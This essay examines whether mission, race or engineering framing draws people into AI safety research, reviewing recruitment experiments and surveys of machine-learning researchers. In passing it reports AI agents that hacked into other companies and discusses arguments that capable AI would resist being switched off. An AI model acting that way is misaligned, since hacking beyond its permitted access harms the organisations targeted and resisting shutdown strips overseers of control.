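Sceptics can point out that groups, advisers and conferences rank above any author as influences. A student may read about AI risk for years and do nothing until she meets someone who offers her a place to work on it. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which covered effective altruists in general, fits this account. In it, 38.7 percent of respondents credited personal contacts with helping them do good, compared with 21.5 percent for books.

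But the gap between people and texts is smaller than it looks. The six authors in the table were mentioned 101 times in total, more than university groups, though some respondents may have named several authors. 80,000 Hours is hard to classify because it publishes articles and a podcast and also advises people individually. Most of the highly ranked programmes present AI safety as a mission. A university group may give a student friends and introductions while also persuading her that AI could cause a catastrophe, and her survey answer doesn't show which of these mattered.

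Bergal's career stories suggest that many people needed both a sense of mission and practical support. In high school, Max believed that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important to make it go well, but he didn't know anyone was working on it. Years later, someone at a retreat offered him a teaching post at a machine-learning course, which led to an internship and then a job. Marius Hobbhahn was given Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He later got a grant, trained at MATS and founded Apollo Research. The mission seems to have helped both men decide what to work on, but neither could have gone far with that work without money or a place to do it.

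The survey is weak evidence about what led people into these careers. Respondents had to remember influences that were often years old, and the funder was partly evaluating its own grants. It also surveyed few people who had encountered the same programmes and gone into other work. If a quarter of those people had also belonged to a university group, the 25 percent figure would give no reason to think that the groups had any effect. A funder can also raise the 60 percent figure by supporting more of the programmes that people already attend, even if none of them becomes more persuasive.

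### Pay and training places

Like MATS, some other programmes have far more applicants than places. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications, and that some safety jobs draw hundreds. Employers still struggle to fill those jobs because few applicants have the skills they want. The best applicants usually have several offers, and AI companies can pay them millions of dollars. The field is also short of experienced managers, so it can't easily turn more beginners into useful researchers.

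Suppose a better pitch raises applications to a programme with 100 places from 1,000 to 2,000. The programme still trains 100 people, but it can choose the best 5 percent of applicants instead of the best 10 percent. If selectors could measure ability perfectly, and the new applicants were as able as the old ones, the average ability of those admitted would rise by about 0.3 standard deviations. If selectors' judgements correlated at only 0.4 with true ability, the gain would be about 0.12 standard deviations. A better pitch would still help, but the programme might gain more from hiring another mentor or improving its selection.

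The shortage of field-builders is more direct evidence that framing has limited influence. 80,000 Hours argues that many people who want to do research would do more good by running programmes that train others. Yet thousands applied to the IAPS fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Most participants so far in a fellowship for organisers of university safety groups have also gone on to research roles. Field-building usually pays less than technical work and looks less impressive on a CV, which fits the view that pay and prestige matter more than framing. But people who choose research may disagree with 80,000 Hours about where they can do the most good, or may enjoy research more.

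There are few good figures on how many people a programme adds to the field. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of them about 10 percentage points more likely to join, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. With an increase of 1 point, that number would be about 10. Choosing between these estimates would require knowing how many similar people joined the field without taking a course.

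Training places also need funders. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly to get more people working on risks from AI, because its members want to prevent a global catastrophe. Even if applicants respond only to stipends and mentors, the mission frame may be one reason the stipends exist. As with DeVita and Congress, a message that doesn't move researchers directly can still affect them by persuading a funder.

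### How to tell the four views apart

A fair test of framing would keep the pay, places, supervisors and problems the same and change only the description of the work. A large, lasting difference in who applied or how they worked would count against the sceptics. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because small experiments can miss effects that matter. If 200 people see each of two advertisements and about 10 percent normally apply, an increase to 14 percent could easily be due to chance, even though it would mean 40 percent more applicants.

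The views also overlap. Sceptics of the mission frame can agree that a mission attracts a few unusually devoted people, and its advocates can agree that those people need salaries. The table gives the prediction that most distinguishes each view.

| View | Applicants | Problem choice | Effort and quality | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | More people who accept lower pay and stay when better offers arrive | Important, neglected problems, even if they offer fewer jobs and citations | More effort for the same pay | A plain description attracts people who are just as able and committed, or mission recruits crowd into fashionable topics |
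| Race | More people who want to beat a rival or meet a deadline | Problems that researchers can solve before the deadline | Faster work | Talk of a race attracts no more able people, or the extra speed causes errors that outweigh it |
| Engineering | More machine-learning researchers, including those who dislike talk of catastrophe | Faults that researchers can study in existing systems | Better-tested work, because experiments expose mistakes quickly | Machine-learning researchers respond just as well to talk of catastrophe, or most recruits move into capabilities research |
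| Framing matters little | Numbers follow pay, training places and mentors | Researchers follow grants, tools and their supervisors' interests | Results depend on skill, supervision and resources | Changing only the description causes a large, lasting difference |

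## Field experiments on recruitment messages and effort

Economists have tested recruitment messages on health workers and entrepreneurs, and have run related experiments on how hard people work for a cause. But nobody appears to have varied only the description of AI safety jobs and then tracked the recruits' work.

### Why randomise the message

Suppose a safety institute replaces a job advertisement that emphasises engineering with one that emphasises its mission in the spring, and gets better applicants in the autumn. The new wording might be the reason, but so might a frightening news story or redundancies at an AI company. Comparing two institutes that use different advertisements has the same problem, because they probably also differ in pay, location and reputation.

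Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides which universities receive the mission advertisement, the two groups should be alike in everything else, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of universities grows. It's safer to randomize whole universities than individual students, because students talk to each other and someone who has seen both advertisements belongs to neither group. But randomizing by university makes the estimates less precise, because two thousand students at twenty universities count as closer to twenty independent observations than to two thousand.

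Randomising job advertisements doesn't by itself separate selection from motivation, because what an advertisement promised may also affect how recruits work. An employer can isolate the selection effect by giving all recruits the same information, training and pay after hiring them. If Y(j, w) is again the output of people who joined under frame j and work under frame w, this design compares Y(M, E) with Y(E, E). An experimenter can isolate the motivation effect by randomising what people hear about the work after they have joined. An employer who did both would observe all four combinations, and could check whether the people a mission attracts are also the most motivated by hearing about it.

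In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real firm and collected data on more than 1,100 job seekers. They fitted a mathematical model of workers' choices to compare selection effects with effects on people at work. This avoids an extra experimental stage, but how well it separates the two effects depends on the model's accuracy.

### Two posters in Zambia

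*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports the most complete experiment of this kind. In 2010, Zambia's government wanted to hire two community health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Charities and churches had provided most of this care, often through volunteers. The new workers would be civil servants who could later train as nurses or clinical officers. The ministry's head of human resources worried about how this would affect them, asking, "Will they be connected to the community?"

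Ashraf and her co-authors randomised the recruitment poster across 48 districts. In half of them, the poster emphasised a career, telling applicants they could join the national health system, meet medical experts and move up to better jobs. In the other half, it emphasised the community, telling applicants they could prevent illness among their family and neighbours and become respected local leaders. The job and the qualifications were the same in both, and neither poster mentioned pay.

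All the recruits then trained together for a year and heard the same facts about promotion. To check whether this had evened out their expectations, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming the job's possible benefits. On arrival, recruits from career districts put 16 percent of their beans on a good future career, and the others put 12 percent. Nearly two years later, the figures were 16 and 15 percent, respectively. Any remaining difference in how the two groups worked was therefore probably a selection effect.

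The posters drew 2,457 applications, and the researchers surveyed the 1,585 people who came to an interview. They scored prosociality by combining applicants' answers about whether they expected to stay in the community and how far they saw its interests as their own. Local panels then chose whom to hire.

| | Career poster | Community poster |
|---|---|---|
| Exam score, average applicant | 24.8 | 23.3 |
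| Exam score, average person hired | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Aims for a higher-ranked health job, applicants | 25% | 19% |
| Aims for a higher-ranked health job, people hired | 36% | 25% |
| Prosociality, average applicant | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| Prosociality, average person hired | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted applicants who were more able, more ambitious and on average somewhat less prosocial. But the people the panels hired were equally prosocial in both groups, and those from career districts had better exam results. The difference in applicants' prosociality is the weakest result in the table, since a gap that size would occur by chance about 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the statistical test. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish that career messages deter prosocial people.

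The results on performance are much stronger. Over 18 months, workers from community-poster districts averaged 319 household visits, including repeat visits, and workers from career-poster districts averaged 94 more, or 29 percent. The career recruits also organised nearly twice as many community meetings. They didn't work longer hours or make shorter visits, and they were no more likely to leave. Since workers reported their own visits by text message, the researchers checked the reports against clinic records and a household survey, and found no sign that career recruits exaggerated more.

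Patients benefited too. In career districts, 30 percent more women gave birth at a health centre, and 20 percent more infants received polio vaccinations. The share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower than the 21 percent in community-poster districts. This is the 25 percent fall in malnutrition that the paper is known for. That figure is less secure on its own, because a difference that large would arise by chance between 6 and 11 percent of the time. It is more convincing alongside the other health measures, which together improved by more than chance can easily explain.

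Feeling misled when they heard about promotion probably does not explain why community-poster recruits worked less. If it did, some of them should have left, and the gap should have narrowed as the surprise wore off. Only 4 percent dropped out during training, and the gap stayed at 30 to 34 visits in each six-month period. The traits the researchers measured, such as exam scores, explained less than half of the gap, so an employer would probably have gained less by keeping the community poster and requiring higher marks than by changing the poster.

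This result is a problem for advocates of the mission frame, since the poster closest to a moral appeal recruited the less effective workers. But both posters advertised a job that obviously helped people, and recruits from both groups put more beans on serving the community than on any other benefit. The experiment therefore shows the effect of emphasising careers when everyone could see the job's purpose, but not the effect of hiding that purpose. All the workers also received the same wage, so the experiment can't test the mission view's main claim, that believers will work for less.

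### The average applicant and the person hired

A recruitment message can make applicants less prosocial on average without making the people hired less prosocial. Suppose, for example, that a job is worth 100 to anyone who takes it, plus whatever value that person places on helping others. Advertising its career prospects makes it seem worth another 20. Each of six people applies if the total exceeds their outside offer. The same comparison determines who joins an organisation with a mission.

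| Exam score | Outside offer | Value of helping | Applies under the community message | Applies under the career message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 105 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 20 | 105 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | 125 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 25 | 125 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | 150 | 10 | No | No |
| 30 | 150 | 40 | No | Yes |

The community message attracts two applicants, who both value helping at 40. The career message attracts five, who value it at 26 on average. If the employer hires the applicant with the best exam score, that person values helping at 40 under either message, but has a score of 30 under the career message and 25 under the community message. Someone who compared only the two applicant pools would miss this and conclude that the career message had put off idealistic people.

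The outside offer of 150 draws away very able people who care little about helping, so the only very able person who applies is one who cares a lot. Ashraf and colleagues therefore expect their result to carry over only where other employers reward ability more than this one does. They add that applicants must know the job helps people and that the employer must be able to recognise ability. In the example, an employer who picked at random from the career pool would get the average value of 26.

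In this example, the career message is better only when the best outside offers are between 140 and 160. If the two most able people could earn only 125 elsewhere, both would apply under the career message, and an employer who looked only at exam scores would have an even chance of hiring the one who cares little, whereas the community message would attract only the one who cares. If they could earn 170 elsewhere, neither message would attract either of them, and the career message would only add a less committed rival at a score of 25.

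### What advertised pay tells applicants

A similar experiment in Uganda had the opposite result to the Zambian one. BRAC, a large development charity, recruits women there as part-time health promoters who visit households, check on pregnant women and sell goods such as soap and medicine for a small profit. Earnings varied so much that BRAC could truthfully use leaflets telling some women that promoters earned up to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $59) and others that they earned at least 7,000 (about $2). Leaflets for a middle group said "up to 30,000". According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, 4,863 women in the recruitment experiment could apply after seeing one of these leaflets, while another 6,845 saw a leaflet and answered questions about the job instead.

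The high pay figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the low figure. About 40 percent of women in the comparison group thought the job put making money ahead of improving health, and the high figure raised that share by 7 percentage points. It also made women who had volunteered in health care less likely to apply. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, concludes that generous pay led applicants to expect the work to do less good for the community.

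In Uganda this affected the people who were eventually appointed. Promoters recruited with the high figure were 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years, and those recruited with the low figure carried out more checks on mothers before and after birth. BRAC responded by presenting the role more as volunteering.

As the example of the six applicants suggests, the countries may have differed partly because recruiters had different numbers of applicants to choose from. A recruiter with only two or three applicants per vacancy can't be very choosy, so the person appointed will resemble the average applicant. Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people per post and gave a lot of weight to exam results. The Ugandan leaflets also emphasised money, which people can want for any purpose, while the Zambian poster offered a career in public health.

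Disappointment may also explain part of the Ugandan result. A woman who joined expecting 200,000 shillings and earned far less had a good reason to quit, whatever her motives for joining. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the 14-point difference to an unpleasant surprise about earnings. The Zambian researchers reduced this problem by giving everyone the facts before work began, but the Ugandan experiment only partly separates the effects of selection and disappointment.

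Recruitment messages don't always have much effect. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a presentation on work against contagious diseases, reports that efforts to improve recruitment changed little, but financial incentives and community monitoring mattered. This supports the sceptics' view that how employers pay and supervise people matters more than how they advertise.

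### Messages to entrepreneurs

The health workers had at most finished secondary school and had few other job options. Technology entrepreneurs are more like AI researchers, and Guzman, Oh and Sen (2020) tested messages on more than 14,000 of them in *What Motivates Innovative Entrepreneurs?* The researchers worked with a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that gives over $1 million a year to young companies that use technology to create economic opportunity.

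Each person saw one of three messages. A social message offered the chance to make a difference using "tech for good", a money message stressed $1.6 million in prizes, and a neutral message invited people to present their "innovative tech solutions". The researchers emailed these to 12,511 people and counted clicks. They showed matching versions of the competition's website to 1,196 readers of a newsletter from AngelList, a site for start-ups and investors, and timed their visits. They also emailed 802 chief executives who had registered but not yet completed the application, which took at least two hours.

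The table shows the response to the money message relative to the social message. The researchers ranked countries and American states by altruism, using a survey of people's willingness to donate.

| Experiment | Men | Women | Less altruistic places | More altruistic places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on emails and website | +55% | −31% | +67% | −60% |
| Time on website | Not recorded | Not recorded | +244 seconds | −309 seconds |
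| Odds of applying | +97% | −24% | +34% | −47% |

Men and people in less altruistic places responded more to money, while women and people in more altruistic places responded more to social impact. The pattern held both for a private click and for a long application that judges would read, which makes it less likely that women responded to the social message only to look like a good fit for the competition.

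The bottom row shows percentage changes in odds, which are larger than the corresponding changes in probability. If 30 percent of men would have applied after the social message, a 97 percent increase in the odds would raise that to about 46 percent, not 59. Only about 200 of the chief executives were women, so the 24 percent drop is uncertain. The website times look least reliable, because the longest total was over 20 hours, presumably from someone who left the page open. On first visits, the differences were only 13 and 26 seconds.

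The neutral message is the most relevant to AI safety because its invitation to present technical solutions resembles the engineering frame. Men's odds of applying were 85 percent higher after this message than after the social one, while women's were 33 percent lower. Each group responded similarly to the money message and the neutral one, so most of the difference between men and women came from the social message, which attracted women and put men off.

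A recruiter who looked only at total clicks would miss this. About 30 percent of the people on the email list were women, and the researchers estimate that the money message would get about a fifth more clicks from such a list than the social message. They estimate that the two would nearly tie on a list with equal numbers of men and women. So the best single message depends on who is already on the list, and choosing it by total clicks would tend to preserve the list's gender mix.

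A smaller British experiment by Ganguli and co-authors sent similar messages to 431 people who were starting social enterprises, many of which had no revenue or paid staff yet. Guzman and colleagues describe its results as roughly consistent with theirs where the two overlap. This second test is useful because its participants had already chosen a social purpose, as most applicants to AI safety programmes presumably have. But the MIT experiments followed people only as far as the application, so they don't show whether the extra applicants had better ideas, and the Zambian experiment gives reason not to infer that from who applied.

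### Working for a cause

To measure a motivation effect, an experimenter has to assign people a cause instead of letting them choose one. In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) did this with 207 American college students during the 2012 presidential election. They surveyed the students' politics, waited about two weeks, then randomly assigned each student to prepare letters to voters for Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. Every student received $20 for 15 minutes' work, and some also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

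Students who worked for their preferred candidate completed 15.6 letters on average, 72 percent more than the 9.1 completed by those who worked for his opponent. Much of this difference comes from refusals. About a third of the mismatched students completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 matched students. Among students who did some work, the difference was about 19 percent.

Pay per letter made up for much of the missing enthusiasm:

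| | Fixed pay only | Fixed pay plus pay per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the preferred candidate | 14.7 letters | 16.6 letters |
| Working for the opponent | 6.3 letters | 11.8 letters |

This fits Besley and Ghatak's theory that a bonus and belief in the mission can substitute for each other. There is also no sign that paying believers for results destroys their motivation, since they worked slightly harder when they earned more.

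An AI safety laboratory seldom employs people who oppose its purpose and is more likely to employ people who are indifferent to it, so it needs to know how far believers outperform the indifferent. Carpenter and Gong asked students beforehand to divide a possible $100 between themselves and a campaign, and treated those who kept everything as indifferent. Matched students produced 27 percent more than this group, and mismatched students 43 percent less. Indifference was not assigned, however, so the indifferent students may have differed from the others in other ways. Earlier experiments, most of which sent money to a charity the worker had chosen, found gains of 10 to 32 percent.

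Choosing a cause may matter more than hearing about it. *Do agents care for the mission of their job?* compares workers who chose a job with a social mission with workers assigned to one. The mission improved the work of only a small group of those assigned to it, but workers who chose it performed much better overall. Choosing may have motivated them, or the keenest workers may have been the ones who chose. Either way, inspiring talks to existing staff will probably have less effect than a comparison between laboratories with devoted staff and ordinary ones would suggest.

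The employer's motives seem to matter too. *What drives motivated agents* found that workers cared mostly about whether the employer shared their mission, and less about whether their work served it. This fits the resignations of OpenAI researchers who could still do safety research there but no longer trusted the company's priorities.

Hearing about a good cause can even make people behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, John List and Fatemeh Momeni employed more than 1,500 workers, hired through the online task marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Telling some of them about the firm's good works increased the number who shirked their main duties by 24 percent. The researchers attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad.

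That finding probably applies less to safety researchers than to other people at AI companies. The firm's good works were separate from the job, whereas safety researchers do good through the job itself, so careless work means doing less good. A closer parallel would be a company that tells its product engineers how much it spends on safety, and so makes them feel that someone else has taken care of it.

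### Researchers with doctorates and better offers

The Zambian result that should carry over best to AI safety is that recruiters can't judge a message by its average applicant. AI safety programmes with far more applicants than places are in a similar position to the Zambian panels, so they should track how the people they admit perform and worry less about whether the whole pool seems sincere. They also have good reason to try several messages, because the entrepreneurs' responses suggest that any single message may put off a group they want.

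The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over. In the Zambian districts, over half of the people with the necessary education had no paid work, and government jobs were rare. Many had never heard of the position, so most of what they knew about it came from the poster. A machine-learning researcher with a doctorate may have several job offers, friends in the field and a settled opinion of AI risk. One advertisement should affect them less, although experiments that randomly assign AI experts material to read about risk give more direct evidence on this.

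High outside offers also affect employers differently. A non-profit that pays far less than AI companies is like the employer in the six-person example, because nearly all the able people who apply care about the work. It can advertise mentors, publications and career prospects with little risk of attracting people who don't care about the work, provided its offer is competitive enough to attract anyone. If an AI company pays safety researchers about as much as capabilities researchers, outside offers screen out hardly anyone, so the company has more reason to stress the mission or test applicants' motives in other ways.

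Ability is also harder to recognise in research. Zambian panels could look at exam results, and the job consisted largely of visits that someone could count. Selectors judging a young researcher's promise will make more mistakes, so the people they hire will be more like the average applicant. The tasks in the effort experiments resemble research even less. Someone can fill envelopes faster for 15 minutes because she likes the candidate, but enthusiasm may not help her find a flaw in her own experiment, and could make her less willing to look for one. In Besley and Ghatak's model, conviction also stops raising effort once an employer has to match good outside offers.

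AI safety programmes could run the missing experiment themselves by randomising advertisements across universities, giving all recruits the same briefing, and having reviewers grade the work without knowing which advertisement each recruit answered. The main obstacle is sample size. The two Zambian posters attracted applicants who differed by about a fifth of a standard deviation in exam scores and ambition. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small in research quality, an experiment needs roughly 400 recruits per advertisement, and more if it randomises whole universities. No single fellowship is likely to be that large, but several programmes could run the experiment together.

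## How AI researchers respond to accounts of AI risk

In studies of their views, AI researchers have read about AI risk, discussed it in interviews, and said which projects they would work on. Most of these studies are small and measure opinions rather than responses to job advertisements, but their participants are much more like the people safety organisations want to hire than the participants in job advertisement studies are.

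### Which introductions researchers liked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, report a pilot study with 28 randomly chosen authors from three leading machine-learning conferences. The participants read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Gates and Burns combined the ratings into a ranking.

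| Rank | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, machine-learning professor | How AI changes as it grows (the opening posts of *More Is Different for AI*) |
| 2 | Vael Gates, postdoctoral researcher | What about 100 AI researchers said about AI risk |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, language-processing researcher | Why others in his field should engage with safety |
| 4 | John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder | Common arguments about alignment |
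| 5 | Stuart Russell, AI professor | Myths about the dangers of AI |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | Current work on alignment |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, researcher at Open Philanthropy | Why alignment could be hard with deep learning |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher at Open Philanthropy | Existential risk from AI that seeks power |

Effective altruists tend to think highly of the three introductions at the bottom. In written comments, participants asked for realism, evidence and the views of AI researchers, and said they disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear. These comments are the most direct support for the engineering frame from the people it is meant to attract.

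The study is also small, and all participants went through the introductions in the same order. Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano came one after another, so if Carlsmith's argument irritated people, it may have lowered their ratings of the next two, although Gates's talk came directly after those and did well. Exact rankings also mean little. Steinhardt's average score for liking was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap that size would arise by chance 29 percent of the time.

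Participants also knew who had written each piece. They may have preferred the way machine-learning researchers write, or trusted names they recognised. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing half the readers Cotra's essay under a well-known professor's name, though this would deceive them.

### Liking an argument and acting on it

Several people who commented on the study noticed that the introductions participants liked better contained less about existential risk. Steinhardt barely argues for it in his posts. A researcher can agree with him that larger models will behave in unexpected ways, give the posts the highest rating, and continue the same work. Gates and Burns didn't ask participants whether they had changed their minds or wanted to work on safety, so a well-written article on another subject could have been rated highest.

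The success of Gates's talk is more encouraging for a recruiter who wants to discuss the danger openly. The talk covers AI risk at length, but by reporting what other machine-learning researchers think, including their objections. Steinhardt's series also defends philosophical thinking about AI, which participants said they disliked. Participants may object less to the subject of catastrophe than to hearing about it from people who seem not to know machine learning. Two introductions are weak evidence for this, and participants knew that Gates was running the survey.

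Another commenter complained that the study assumed the arguments were correct and only their presentation needed work. If researchers reject an argument because they have found a mistake in it, a more appealing version might only distract them from the mistake. Recruiters have to ask sceptics for their reasons to know whether this is happening.

### Ninety-seven conversations

Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. Some who disagreed said that developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch them.

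In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports contacting 86 researchers five or six months after their interviews, of whom 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

These figures are impressive for a single conversation, but Gates had no comparison group. Some of these researchers would have changed their views anyway as language models improved. Others may have reported an effect out of politeness, because Gates had spent an hour taking their opinions seriously. Interviewing a second group about something else would have shown how many people report a lasting effect after any long interview.

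Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. The share among all 97 researchers was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. About 12 people later did something new at work, and none of them had expressed this interest. If interest and action were unrelated, the chance of this happening would be roughly one in ten. This is only weak evidence that stated interest doesn't predict action, but a recruiter who contacts only the people who sound keen might miss some who would act.

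Most of the potentially interested researchers wanted to learn more about the problem or wanted a specific question to work on. Gates concluded that field-builders should offer concrete projects close to what researchers already do. This agrees with Myers's finding that biologists mostly stay near their previous topics even when offered a lot of money to move. Some who weren't interested said they would need to see the problem in current systems. Recruiters can now give them better examples than they could in 2022, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked into other companies in July 2026.

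One of Gates's results counts against the claim that talk of catastrophe puts off the most able researchers. Those who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index (a measure of how many widely cited papers someone has written) and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates examined dozens of such relationships without correcting for how many were tested, so some would look strong by chance. People at leading universities may also have met more safety researchers. Even so, there is no sign in these interviews that the strongest researchers are the least willing to consider the arguments.

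### Four readings assigned at random

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to testing frames. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) answered. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read one of four passages, and then rated the statements again.

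The survey software randomly assigned each person one of four passages. One was from the Russell essay that Gates and Burns had used, one was an old warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one was from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's account of the race to superintelligence. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about a method for blocking malicious uses of AI. It mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists. Comparing people who read Aschenbrenner with people who read WIRED therefore comes close to comparing the race frame with the engineering frame.

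Participants became slightly more concerned after reading the passages, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field also found no significant difference between the passages. Readers found Russell's the most plausible, though not by a reliable margin. One participant dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to predicting the future by extending a graph.

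Field takes the similar responses as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews. One group sees AI as a tool people can control, and the other sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Field could be right, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful difference between the passages' effects.

### What so small a test could miss

Only 87 people got past the reading into the final part of the survey, or about 22 per passage. The smallest gap between two passages that a test like this will reliably find is approximately

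2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people who read each passage. The 2.8 comes from two conventional choices: accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and wanting an 80 percent chance of finding a gap that is really there. With n = 22 and s = 1.1, which is close to the spread in Field's data, the answer is about 0.9 points on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5.

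Field's own results show how large that is. The table gives answers from before the reading, where 5 means strong agreement.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 |
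| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 |

Safety researchers and academics differ by 0.76 points on whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A difference in responses between readers of two short passages would have had to be larger than that to be reliably detected. It is unreasonable to expect an effect that large from less than five minutes of reading.

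A difference of 0.2 points might still matter to a field-builder who reaches thousands of people. Detecting a difference that small would take about 470 readers per passage, or nearly 1,900 for all four. Only 8 percent of the people Field emailed continued past the reading, so a study of that size would require almost 24,000 invitations.

Comparing each person's answers before and after reading can detect smaller effects, because it removes most of the variation from disagreements people already had. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, the smallest detectable difference between two passages falls to about 0.6 points, and the smallest detectable average change across all 87 people falls to about 0.2. Field's experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that short readings don't change experts' minds much on average, but weak evidence that all readings work equally well. Even the average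 could be misleading if the 24 people who dropped out included those who disliked their passage most.

### Unfamiliar ideas

Field also asked participants how well they knew some of the main ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that capable AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Participants who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with safety research and don't fundamentally disagree with it. If so, a patient explanation should work better than a more stirring appeal.

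However, the correlation is weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to read about it. Some of the correlation probably comes from the few safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship on AI safety. Their work explains both why they know the vocabulary and why they worry about the risk.

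### Support for safety research

Many AI researchers who have never worked on safety say they want more of it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, conducted in September and October 2019 with a 17 percent response rate. Sixty-eight percent said AI safety should have a higher priority, compared with just under half in a similar survey in 2016.

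A change in wording may explain some of the increase. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of safety differed from the earlier one. They described it as work that makes AI more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what its operator wants, which is close to the engineering frame. In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, the research project behind the 2016 survey, asked a much larger group a similar question, and about 70 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Field notes that roughly 40 percent of respondents to that survey saw more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome.

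A researcher can support AI safety research without worrying much about the risks or wanting to change jobs to work on them. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of participants must have agreed with both.

Zhang and colleagues' results are less promising for recruiters who use the race frame. They asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 problems, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers rated most of them about 2.5, but rated the risks of competition between America and China only 1.8, the lowest score. The American public rated those risks 2.5. Researchers who had been undergraduates in China rated them 2.3, and those who had studied in Europe rated them 1.6.

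Talk of national rivalry may therefore be more persuasive to voters and politicians than to researchers. But the question was about managing the risks of competition, not winning it. Zhang and colleagues point out that some researchers may consider the risks real but doubt that companies and governments can do much about them. The answers also date from 2019, well before the dispute over pacing.

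### Projects they would refuse

People's willingness to join a project can depend heavily on its purpose. In 2018, Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract for software that identifies objects in images, and several resigned. In spring 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked AI professionals at American companies about work for the Department of Defense to learn whether such objections were common (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*).

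Each participant read one of five randomly assigned descriptions of a hypothetical contract. Four of them described either using machine learning to predict extreme weather for disaster relief or building augmented-reality headsets for soldiers in battle, and presented the project as either an American effort or one with allies. The fifth described improving the department's office work.

Of the people who read about American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on the project, compared with 81 percent for disaster relief with allies and 42 percent for American battlefield headsets. Each group had 19 to 27 people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between relief and combat is too large to attribute to chance.

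This shows that AI professionals care what their work is for, which some sceptics of framing doubt. It doesn't show that describing the same work differently would affect them, because weather prediction and battlefield headsets are different jobs. The closest thing to a pure framing test was the comparison between an American effort and one with allies, since the technical work was the same in both. The difference wasn't significant, but with about 40 people in one group and 50 in the other, Aiken and colleagues could reliably have detected only a gap of nearly 30 percentage points or more in the share who were willing to do the work.

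Aiken and colleagues also varied the email that invited people to take the survey. Removing references to national security made no clear difference to the response rate. Each trial version went to a few hundred people, and only 3 to 6 percent of them responded, so any effect smaller than roughly a doubling could have gone undetected.

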